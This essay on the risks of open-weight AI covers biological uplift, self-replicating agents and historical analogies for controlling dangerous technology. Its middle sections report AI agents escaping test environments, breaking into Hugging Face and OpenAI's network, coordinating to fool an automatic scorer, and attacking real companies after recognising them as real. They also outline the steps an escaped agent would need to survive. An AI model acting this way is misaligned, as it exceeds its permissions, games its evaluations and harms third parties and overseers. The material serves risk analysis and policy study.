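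The Active Site trial offers some reassurance. Beginners who had the leading models of mid-2025 for eight weeks, without the usual filters, did not gain the skills of a virologist. Anyone can now download roughly equivalent models.

The trial offers no such reassurance about models like Mythos 5. If open-weight models trail in biology by the four to eight months that testers have measured for general ability, one as capable as Mythos 5 would appear between October 2026 and February 2027. The lag could be longer if developers filter dangerous biology out of the training data, but a single developer that doesn't would be enough to remove the extra delay. ChinaTalk considers Chinese models worse than American ones at withholding dangerous biological information.

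Once such a model is public, the remaining obstacles are the materials, the practical skill and the risk of being caught. If these all fail, vaccines and protective equipment are the last defense. Governments can tighten control of the materials without the cooperation of any AI developer. ChinaTalk proposes DNA screening as a subject for talks between Washington and Beijing because it would put little burden on either country's AI industry. Given the dates above, a model that could significantly help a well-funded group might be freely available at least eight months before the American screening policy takes full effect.

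## Could a careless user release an AI that cannot be shut down?

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, so it can run programs, send messages and buy things as well as write text. A careless user might give an agent a harmless job, and to finish it the agent might break into other people's computers without his permission and copy itself onto them. He could turn off his own machine, but the copies would keep running, and nobody would have a single switch to stop them all.

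Something similar happened in 1988 without any AI. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a small program that copied itself between computers. He meant it to spread unnoticed, but he misjudged how often it should copy itself, and it overloaded thousands of machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the program had clogged the network and the message arrived too late. Within a few days, programmers at several universities worked out how to remove it. The program could break into computers only in the few ways Morris had built in, whereas an AI agent could look for new ones.

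### What an AI would need to survive on its own

An agent that outlasted its owner's attempts to stop it would need four things:

- **The weights.** A developer can stop an agent that uses a closed model by closing the account, but an agent that uses an open-weight model may be running on the same machine as the file.
- **Computing power.** The copies need machines with enough memory to run the model.
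- **Money or stolen accounts.** The agent has to rent those machines or break into somebody else's.
- **A way to avoid removal.** The owners of the machines, and the companies that host them, will try to get rid of the agent once they notice it.

AISI tests models on simplified versions of these steps, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying time on a cloud company's computers. On the 11 tasks covered in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The leading models were best at getting money and computing power, but they struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access afterwards.

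AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing. For example, an agent with a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. AISI also had no evidence that any model had tried to copy itself unprompted.

### Tests of the whole process

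In a May 2026 test, Palisade Research told an AI agent to break into a server and install a working copy of its own model there (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). The researchers gave the agent no help after that single instruction, and they checked whether the new copy answered requests. Basckeira's *AI Agents Can Self-Replicate Across Networks* (2026) reports that the best success rate had risen from 6 to 81 per cent in a year. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest rate. A small open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which needed only one specialised chip, succeeded 33 per cent of the time, as often as OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

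The models were following instructions, so the results show that they could do this but not whether they would do it unprompted. Security experts also doubted that the method would work well outside a laboratory. The largest models take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, and one expert told Live Science, in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that copying one is nothing like spreading a small worm, a program that copies itself across a network. Moving that much data around a company's network would probably set off alarms. Over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model would take more than four and a half days to send.

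Smaller models are much easier to move. A model with 30 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take a little over three hours to copy over the same connection. Not every infected machine has to hold the model. Researchers at the University of Toronto describe on CleverHans an experimental worm that runs an open-weight model on the more powerful machines it has taken over. The weaker machines send their questions to the more powerful ones.

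In October, Anthropic published experiments with cheap and often poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion weights could complete many of the steps needed to self-replicate but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in a simplified test from which Anthropic had removed some of the security. The company predicted that small models could spread on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, though it expected them to spread slowly.

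Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this an interesting paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility was worth considering but warned against treating it as a prediction, since nobody knows how likely it is. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, but its result for GLM-5.2 matters even without the forecast, because anyone can already download that model and the remaining protection comes from the security measures that Anthropic removed from its test.

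### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best evidence about carelessness comes from the companies that make the models. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises, some of which were impossible to solve. It had left off many of the safeguards in its customers' versions to measure everything the models could do. It had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

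METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated by posting more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. These findings are approximate because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

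The agents gained nothing from the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had the answer they were supposed to find. They kept going because they had read that the scorer would also check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version did not. Some agents noted that they probably didn't have permission for the attack but joined in anyway, while others refused.

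OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. An agent left the first unauthorised message on 12 May, during training. In late May, a team inside the company noticed that agents were leaving such messages and using the internet, which was forbidden. But the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. They had the affected software rebuilt and let the tests resume, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but wasn't using it on these tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. Axios came to a similar conclusion in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), based on the company's technical report, which describes several warnings that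 OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. The agents entered its main systems on 11 July, and it cut off their access on 13 July, according to a blog post by Dubach. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords and keys without knowing whose agents had attacked it or whether they used a closed or an open-weight model. It first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

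The agents then attacked OpenAI's internal network. By 19 July they had full control of one of its research clusters. An alert that day finally led staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and later locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. Hugging Face had removed the agents from its own systems, but OpenAI had to stop them from attacking anyone else.

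### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had broken into three real organisations, in incidents going back to April. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments.

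In the first incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In every run, the model identified the company as real at some point but continued the attack.

In the second, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The site's security system removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 computers had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords from that machine to get further into the company's systems. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped by itself when it identified the target as real.

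Anthropic and Irregular were both careless. Neither had checked properly whether the test machines could reach the internet, and neither was watching the tests closely enough to notice when they did. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review and found the first signs of trouble. Four days later it told two of the three organisations, which had not noticed the break-ins, and tried to contact the third but couldn't reach it.

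Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which mostly believed they were in a simulation. That is a fair description, but careless users are likely to make operational mistakes too. The second incident is also one example of how an agent copes with real obstacles. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account and tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. Each attempt failed, although AISI's simplified tests had suggested that getting money was one of the easier steps. The model then found a free email provider that didn't require a phone number, so the lack of money only delayed it.

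### A careless owner without a security team

OpenAI and Anthropic have security teams, detailed records of what their agents do, and control over the computers that run them. Even so, OpenAI took more than two months to understand what its agents were doing, and some of Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for about three months. Someone who leaves an open-weight agent running on a rented machine over a weekend may keep no records.

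A careless user would also lack protections that aren't part of the model's weights. After the incident, OpenAI found that its model's tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Someone who downloads a model has to supply the equivalent himself, and if he doesn't know that, he could be running something like the version that attacked Hugging Face.

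The company incidents may exaggerate the danger in one respect, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both told their agents to hack something, and a careless user is more likely to ask for help with a spreadsheet or a website. But an agent can turn to hacking during ordinary work. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked three copies of Claude to rewrite a shared program in a different programming language. Their goals conflicted, and they released self-copying malicious software against one another. Copying that small program is much easier than copying the model itself, but nobody had asked them to do it. Anthropic designed the experiment to resemble behaviour it had already seen in real use.

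Private users may also cause less trouble than companies. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the ones that caused the trouble used an enormous amount of computing power. According to METR, these agents together achieved results that none could have achieved alone. Hardly any private user could pay for that much computing power. Closed models carried out all the break-ins that the two companies disclosed in July, which fits Tse and colleagues' doubts that publishing weights adds to this risk.

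Companies also usually reach a new ability first, so they should discover that a model can survive on its own before the public gets one that can. This helps only if they notice the ability early enough to prepare. If an open-weight model follows four to seven months after a closed one, a company that takes three months to notice the problem has lost about half the time available to prepare, or more.

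### Can people remove every copy?

Nobody has publicly documented an AI that kept itself running for long on machines its owner didn't control. Anthropic found that none of its models had copied itself out of the tests, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention any agent copying the weights. Mint's *From smart TVs to ovens* notes that Anthropic's October experiments don't show that AI is spreading by itself in the real world. But the two victims who hadn't noticed Anthropic's models show that such a case could go unreported.

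Many people would try to stop an escaped agent. If it rented computers, the hosting company could close its account. If it used a large model, it would need expensive machines whose owners would probably notice someone else using them. It could hide more easily on neglected household devices, but those have little computing power.

People could stop an escaped agent without finding all its copies at once, as long as they removed copies faster than the agent replaced them. Suppose each copy takes ten days to set up another. If owners remove copies after five days on average, each copy leaves half a successor, and one escaped agent leads to about two copies in total, counting the first. If removal takes 20 days, each copy leaves two successors and their number keeps growing. Anthropic expects small models to spread slowly, which would help people who check their machines remove copies in time.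 It would help less with television boxes, which their owners may not check for years.

The evidence on removal is mixed. The software site removed Mythos 5's package in about an hour and Hugging Face expelled OpenAI's agents in about two days, but two of Anthropic's victims noticed nothing until the company told them. An agent that can improvise would be harder to remove than Morris's program or WannaCry, because if people fixed the flaw it had used, it could look for another. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Geo News that this ability to improvise troubled him.

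An AI that survived in this way would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. Criminals have run networks of hijacked household devices for years, and the usual results are fraud, spam and websites knocked offline. To cause a catastrophe, the AI would have to damage something essential, such as a power grid, or become much more capable than it was when it escaped.

### Why a defence against people may not work against an AI

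Some of the measures that protect people from hackers would work equally well against a runaway agent. A patch closes a flaw to humans and agents alike, and a hospital with good backups can recover from either kind of attack. Measures that depend on the culprit being human are less useful. The police might identify a careless owner before he knew that anything was wrong, but arresting him wouldn't stop the copies. A ransomware gang stops when it gets its money or when the risk becomes too great, but OpenAI's agents carried on for days after they had the answer they needed, even though this benefited no one.

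Toner accepts that her plan for preparing society may not work against machines more capable than people. The plan relies on defenders knowing some time in advance what attackers will be able to do. If a machine is better than the defenders at finding weaknesses, they may not be able to predict what it will try, however long they have to prepare.

That concern applies more to future models than to the open-weight models of 2026. An escaped copy of GLM-5.2 would have the kind of fixed capability that Toner thinks society can adapt to. It wouldn't improve unless it retrained itself or switched to a newer model, while the people trying to remove it would get better tools every few months. Early escapes might therefore be a nuisance that people learn to deal with, which would better prepare them for the escape of a more capable model.

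Toner suspects that this danger, more than terrorism, often motivates demands to stop the spread of AI. When she presses people who make such demands, many turn out to be at least as worried about an AI takeover as about terrorism. She thinks they talk about hackers and terrorists because those sound more respectable. Many also want much less than a permanent ban, such as a delay of a year or two before developers publish the weights of a model with new abilities. Toner's own position is close to that.

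## What happened when other dangerous technologies spread?

Governments have often tried to keep dangerous technologies out of the wrong hands, with mixed results. Eight decades after the first atomic explosion, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have had one. But the United States stopped trying to contain strong encryption within ten years of its arrival on home computers, and violent groups have used dynamite, Kalashnikov rifles and shop-bought drones effectively.

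Five features help explain the difference. A technology is easier to control if it needs a scarce physical input, costs a lot to copy and is hard to use unnoticed. If control fails, people can still live with the technology when they have a defence against it or when one user can't do much harm. The entries in this table are rough judgments.

| Technology | Scarce physical input | Cost of another copy | Visibility | Defence | Harm one user or small group can do |
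|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Very high | High: large plants | Hardly any | Destroy a city |
| Biological weapons | Usually none | Low with a live sample | Low | Vaccines, drugs, quarantine | From no deaths to a pandemic |
| Chemical weapons | Some controlled ingredients | Moderate | Low until use | Masks, antidotes | Usually dozens of deaths at most |
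| Encryption | None | Almost nothing | Low | Informers, seized phones | Hide a crime |
| Dynamite | Factory-made explosive | Low | High after use | Licences, searches | Dozens of deaths |
| Kalashnikov rifle | None | Low, but needs a factory | High in use | Armed police, armour | Dozens of deaths |
| Commercial drones | None | Low | Fairly high in use | Jamming, nets, guns | Usually a few deaths |
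| Published AI weights | Chips to train and run, none to copy | Almost nothing | Low on a private machine | Patches, DNA screening, vaccines | Disputed |

### Nuclear weapons

About seven in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind a uranium bomb needs. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions and is only about 1 per cent heavier, so separating the two takes a large plant full of specialised machines. A bomb can also be made from plutonium, which states produce in a reactor and extract from dangerously radioactive fuel.

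Lack of knowledge has been a smaller obstacle. In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no access to classified information to design an atom bomb, and in under three years they produced a design the laboratory considered workable. Libya later bought a bomb design and parts for enrichment machines from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, but it had made no material for a bomb when it gave up its programme in 2003.

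Governments built their controls on nuclear weapons around the material needed to make them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that no nuclear material has gone missing. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, and its agreements covered 190 states.

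President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counts nine, with an estimated 12,187 warheads between them in January 2026 (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the explanation, since many countries also relied on an American promise to defend them. The political scientist Robert Trager notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) that some critics think the non-proliferation system has done more harm than good, because sharing civilian nuclear technology helped some states towards a weapon.

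Iran shows both the strengths and the limits of controlling a material. Before American air strikes in June 2025, inspectors calculated that it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. A bomb needs about 90 per cent, which takes little further enrichment. Starting with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, a plant has to remove about 988 of the unwanted ones to reach 60 per cent, and only about four more to reach 90. The head of the IAEA has said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

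Inspectors should check such material every month. But Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites since the strikes, and by February 2026 the agency could no longer confirm the stockpile's location or size, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports. In November, Iran was still refusing to let inspectors into an enrichment plant or show them its design plans (CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

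Outsiders know roughly how much Iranian uranium they are looking for, and satellites can photograph lorries at the entrance to the tunnels where Iran has stored it. But nobody could make a similar estimate of how many people have saved a copy of an open-weight model.

Diplomacy around the treaty is also in poor shape. The conference that reviews it ended without agreement in May 2026, as it had in 2015 and 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that experts expect the treaty to survive but with less legitimacy. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026.

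In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the relative success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has required an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They think it was possible only because nuclear weapons are so hard to build without enriched uranium.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Biological weapons don't require a hard-to-make material like enriched uranium, because germs multiply by themselves. A laboratory that makes vaccines can also look much like one that makes weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which states began signing in 1972, bans the weapons but provides no inspectors.

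The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them for Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible.

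Trager thinks the bans on biological and chemical weapons have probably made both kinds much less important in world affairs, despite the Soviet violation of the treaty. By 2022, Syria was the only state that had recently claimed to have biological weapons, and scientists could not admit to working on them.

A government that has to hide a weapon can't openly threaten anyone with it, sell it, or train a whole army to use it. It also has to find scientists who will give up publishing their work and keep the secret for years. It faces these difficulties even if nobody ever punishes it for having the weapon.

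Trager admits nobody can be sure what would have happened without the treaty. He suspects some leaders would have used the weapons to shock their enemies or their own people. But he says agreement was easier because some powerful countries considered these weapons less effective than others they had. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. The treaty may therefore get some credit for a decision governments had partly made without it.

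Chemical weapons are more useful on a battlefield than biological ones, and according to Trager, that is why states insisted on monitoring when they banned them. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. But the ban didn't stop Syria's government from gassing its own people, or the Islamic State group from making and using mustard agent. Neither treaty deterred Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological attacks failed because the group lacked competence.

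In biology, too, a scarce input has become less scarce. Since the eradication of smallpox, only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, have officially kept samples of the virus. But in 2017 Canadian scientists announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered by mail. Guarding the official samples is no longer enough when a skilled laboratory can work from a published genetic sequence, so governments have turned to screening DNA orders.

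### Encryption

Encryption is the closest precedent for a dangerous file that anyone can copy. For most of the 20th century, armies and spies were the main users of strong encryption, and American law treated it as a munition that required an export licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Copies soon appeared on computers abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years on suspicion of illegal arms exports, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

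The US government feared that encryption would let criminals and terrorists talk without the police listening. It wanted a backdoor that would let officials read any encrypted message, and in the meantime it allowed companies to export only weak encryption. A common limit was a 40-bit key. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^40 possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French researcher found one by trying keys on borrowed computers for eight days. With a 128-bit key, the same search would take 2^88 times as long, far longer than the age of the universe. Foreign customers therefore had good reason to buy stronger encryption than American companies could export.

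The mathematics behind strong encryption had been public since the 1970s, and by 1999 companies in more than 30 other countries were selling encryption products. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of an encryption algorithm. Zimmermann's supporters published PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules didn't cover books, and anyone abroad could scan the pages. Some judges ruled that the Constitution protected source code as speech, and American software firms complained that they were losing business. In 2000 the US government lifted most of the restrictions.

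Kapoor and Narayanan stress what followed, including online banking and shopping, which depend on encryption. But the export controls left a weakness that remained after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many websites and browsers use the weak keys designed for export 20 years earlier.

Encryption has certainly made some crime possible, though nobody has measured how much. Drug gangs use encrypted phones, and ransomware depends on encryption. But the police have other ways to investigate, such as seizing unlocked phones, recruiting informers and studying who calls whom. French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and Europol later counted more than 6,500 arrests as a result. The FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone service.

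Supporters of open-weight models can fairly cite this history as a warning about restricting software that has many good uses. It is less useful for judging how dangerous a particular model is. Encryption can hide a bomb plot, but the plotters still have to build the bomb. If a model could help them build it, losing control of its weights might do much more harm than the spread of encryption did.

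### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for use in mining and construction. Audrey Kurth Cronin, an American security scholar, writes in *Power to the People* (2020) that people carried out dynamite attacks in 52 countries between 1867 and 1934, killing several heads of state. Anarchist newspapers encouraged the bombers, and dynamite factories opened around the world. According to Cronin's figures, attacks became more common as dynamite got cheaper.

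She distinguishes closed technological revolutions, in which governments and elites control access, from open ones, in which the public can buy a technology, change it and find new uses for it. Nuclear weapons belong to a closed revolution and dynamite to an open one. Like the Combating Terrorism Center, she finds that violent groups prefer cheap, adaptable tools. She adds that these tools tend to be simple, portable and easy to hide, and are seldom the newest inventions. Open-weight models fit much of that description, although the strongest aren't yet simple to run.

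The link between price and attacks doesn't prove that cheap dynamite caused the wave of terrorism. Anarchism was spreading in the same years for political reasons, and anarchists who wanted to kill kings could have used pistols. But cheap dynamite let a few people do damage that would once have required a cannon.

Governments adapted without banning dynamite, which mines and railways needed. Britain made it a serious crime in 1883 to possess explosives for an unlawful purpose, and London's police set up a special branch to deal with Irish bombers. The United States required licences for explosives during the First World War. Protection also reduced liberty. Kapoor and Narayanan say that dynamite attacks helped bring about the FBI's expanding surveillance.

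The attacks never came close to destroying a society. One of the worst in the United States, on Wall Street in 1920, killed 38 people, and nobody was ever convicted. A country couldn't recover from an unsolved nuclear explosion the way it can from an unsolved crime on that scale.

American lawmakers faced a similar problem when bomb-making instructions reached the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban whose first draft would have covered any such instructions online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime, so it didn't affect chemistry teachers or, in practice, most of the instructions.

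The Kalashnikov spread differently, because a powerful state gave it away. The Soviet Union first kept the rifle secret, then supplied it to allies and rebel movements to gain influence, so terrorists did not have to steal the design. The rifle was sturdy and easy to use, and Cronin links its spread to insurgents' greater success after 1945. Tens of millions of these rifles now exist, and a well-kept one works for decades, so even if production stopped completely, there would be plenty for several generations of fighters.

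States have adapted to the Kalashnikov much less successfully than to dynamite. Rich countries with effective police keep most automatic rifles off their streets. In countries where the government is weak or at war, rebels have used them to kill enormous numbers of people. This matters for AI because a defence that works in London may not exist in Mali, even though people in both places can download the same model.

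### Commercial drones

The Islamic State's drones show how fast a civilian product can become a weapon. As Iraqi forces fought to retake Mosul in 2016 and 2017, the group used small commercial drones to drop grenades on soldiers with surprising accuracy. General Raymond Thomas, who led American special forces, described a day when about 70 drones flew over the battle and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped.

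Within months, the defenders were jamming the radio signals that controlled the drones and attacking the workshops that prepared them. DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, changed its software so that its drones would not fly over much of Iraq and Syria. Users could get round this by building drones from parts or by modifying the software, just as people remove safeguards from AI models. Iraqi forces took the city in July 2017.

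But rebels in Syria, drug cartels in Mexico and jihadists in West Africa have used drones since then, and newer models that trail a thin optical cable are immune to radio jamming. The attacks have killed many people, usually a few at a time. To kill thousands, an attacker needs thousands of drones or a much deadlier payload, and both are harder to get than a single drone.

Autonomous weapons choose their targets without a human operator. Trager says that building a large swarm of them would probably take the resources of a large organisation, but that their software can spread by copying. He thinks governments could still slow this by punishing those who pass the software on, but that this would be much harder after a powerful country had let it out.

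### Which of these does AI resemble?

Control has lasted longest where the technology depends on a scarce material, and it failed soonest for encryption, which can be copied like any other information. This pattern comes from only seven cases, and nuclear weapons are the only clear success of control. Biological weapons don't fit the pattern neatly. They need no rare material, yet hardly anyone has used them, probably because they are hard to make well and few people want to start an epidemic.

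Training a frontier model is partly like enriching uranium. It takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, most of which are made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Smugglers have got some chips past the American export controls, but a whole data centre is hard to hide. Published weights are much more like the encryption software PGP, because anyone can copy them. Running the weights falls in between, because it takes some chips, but few enough to rent.

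Chips would be a lasting chokepoint if a dangerous ability always required the same number of them. Toner's imaginary bomb, which needs less uranium every year, shows what could happen if the requirement fell instead. Inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb. If that amount fell threefold a year, it would be about 100 grams after five years and less than half a gram after ten. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance has fallen about that fast. Some 20 tonnes of ordinary soil contain half a gram or so of uranium-235, so anyone able to extract it from a garden would have enough for a bomb.

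The nuclear chokepoint has also weakened a little. Modern centrifuges enrich uranium with about a fiftieth of the electricity the older method needed, which makes a plant much easier to hide. But that improvement took decades, and a bomb still requires a minimum amount of fissile material, set by physics. Planning a cyberattack presumably requires some minimum amount of computing power too, but nobody knows what it is.

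Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to uranium. That claim is too strong for training frontier models, but about right for capabilities someone has already published. They add that governments had to build the system of nuclear controls only once, whereas the next powerful digital technology after AI would raise the same questions.

AI treaties will probably also be harder to agree on. Trager says that arms control generally doesn't happen when it limits the power of the powerful. Governments could give up anthrax without losing much because they had other weapons, but they expect AI to make their armies stronger and their economies richer. They would give up less under a treaty that only kept the most dangerous abilities from private groups, and Washington and Beijing both have reason to want one.

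Private companies also have far more influence over AI than they had over the bomb, since no mining company in 1950 could have decided on its own to give everyone enriched uranium. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that frontier laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules, and that their decisions about releasing models can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction.

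Societies also had longer to get used to the older technologies. Sixteen years passed between Nobel's patent on dynamite and Britain's law against bombings, and even the Soviet Union, with spies inside the American project, needed four years to copy the atom bomb. Open-weight models have lately trailed closed ones by four to eight months.

No past technology has been both as easy to copy as PGP and as deadly as a nuclear weapon. Bostrom had to invent one for his thought experiment about easy nukes. Encryption, dynamite and leaked cyber tools are reasonable guides if AI's worst use turns out to be more and better hacking, and they suggest that the damage would be serious but survivable. If AI lets a few people make a pandemic, the best historical guide is the incomplete record of biological weapons.

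### Does past survival prove anything?

These comparisons include only inventions that humanity survived, because nobody would be left to write the history of one that wiped everyone out. The historical record would therefore contain no such disaster whether past inventions had been safe or people had been lucky.

Survival can be evidence even though only survivors can observe it, as the philosopher John Leslie illustrates with a story about a firing squad. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. He couldn't have noticed anything if they had hit him, but he would still be foolish to dismiss his survival for that reason. The marksmen more likely meant to miss than all missed by chance.

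Estimates of how dangerous these technologies are can depend heavily on whether our survival so far counts as evidence. Suppose someone in 1945 thought the coming technologies were equally likely to be very dangerous, with a 20 per cent chance per decade of killing everyone, or fairly safe, with a 1 per cent chance. The chance of surviving eight decades would be 17 per cent in the dangerous case and 92 per cent in the safe one. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the probability that the technologies are very dangerous falls from 50 per cent to about 15. If it doesn't count, because only survivors can ask the question, the probability stays at 50. Philosophers still disagree about which treatment is right.

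Most of the fear discussed here doesn't depend on the answer. A terrorist attack that killed a million people would leave billions to remember it, and even a disaster at Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization would leave 85 per cent of humanity alive. The absence of such attacks is therefore evidence that they have been difficult, or that few people have wanted to commit them.

None of the seven older technologies in the table devastated civilization, but seven cases are too few to rule out a 10 per cent chance that the eighth will. If each of the seven had carried that risk, there would still have been a 48 per cent chance (0.9 to the seventh power) that none would devastate civilization.

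We can learn more from near misses, because people live through them. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Several such incidents suggest that the nuclear powers have survived partly by luck. Terrorists seem to have remained far from having a nuclear bomb. One of the largest known black-market seizures of highly enriched uranium, in Prague in 1994, was 2.7 kilograms, about a tenth of what inspectors assume a bomb requires.

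## What could still protect people after a capability has spread?

Nobody can recall a dangerous model from thousands of private computers, but for a disaster to happen, someone with a copy still has to carry out an attack, the attack has to work, and the damage has to outpace the repairs. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the route to a disaster into five stages, with a chance for people to intervene before each one. Somebody develops a capability, it becomes available, somebody uses it, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider consequences.

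Some people want to stop anyone from developing the capability. Supporters of nonproliferation want to keep it from becoming widely available. Bostrom examines what it would take for governments to catch people before they use it, without saying whether governments should try. Others would focus on making attacks fail and limiting the damage. Once anyone can download a capability, the only options left are catching people before they use it, making attacks fail, and limiting the damage. Preventing development and spread still matters for more dangerous capabilities that haven't spread yet.

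### Keeping the next capability scarce

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for nonproliferation of some AI capabilities. They think everybody should have a technology that helps defenders more than attackers, but governments should restrict one that helps attackers more if a single successful attack could be catastrophic. They would restrict AI that can engineer pathogens or attack critical infrastructure, because pathogens spread faster than scientists can develop a cure, and utilities may leave software unpatched for years or decades when their plants can't stop running or the software's developer has gone out of business.

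One proposal is to regulate advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, owners would report every resale, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. A chip could also measure how long signals take to travel between it and several landmarks at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the landmark. If the chip were in the wrong country, it could switch itself off.

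Developers would also have to protect their weights from terrorists and from employees who believe everyone should have them. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think companies can realistically keep out the most capable states, and they worry more about publication than about theft by a rival superpower. They want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Closed models would need strong safeguards, and companies would give fuller access to scientists whose identity they had checked.

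Toner calls their paper an unusually clear statement of the position she rejects. She mainly objects that a given capability keeps getting cheaper to build, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and a country relying on nonproliferation would have few other defences.

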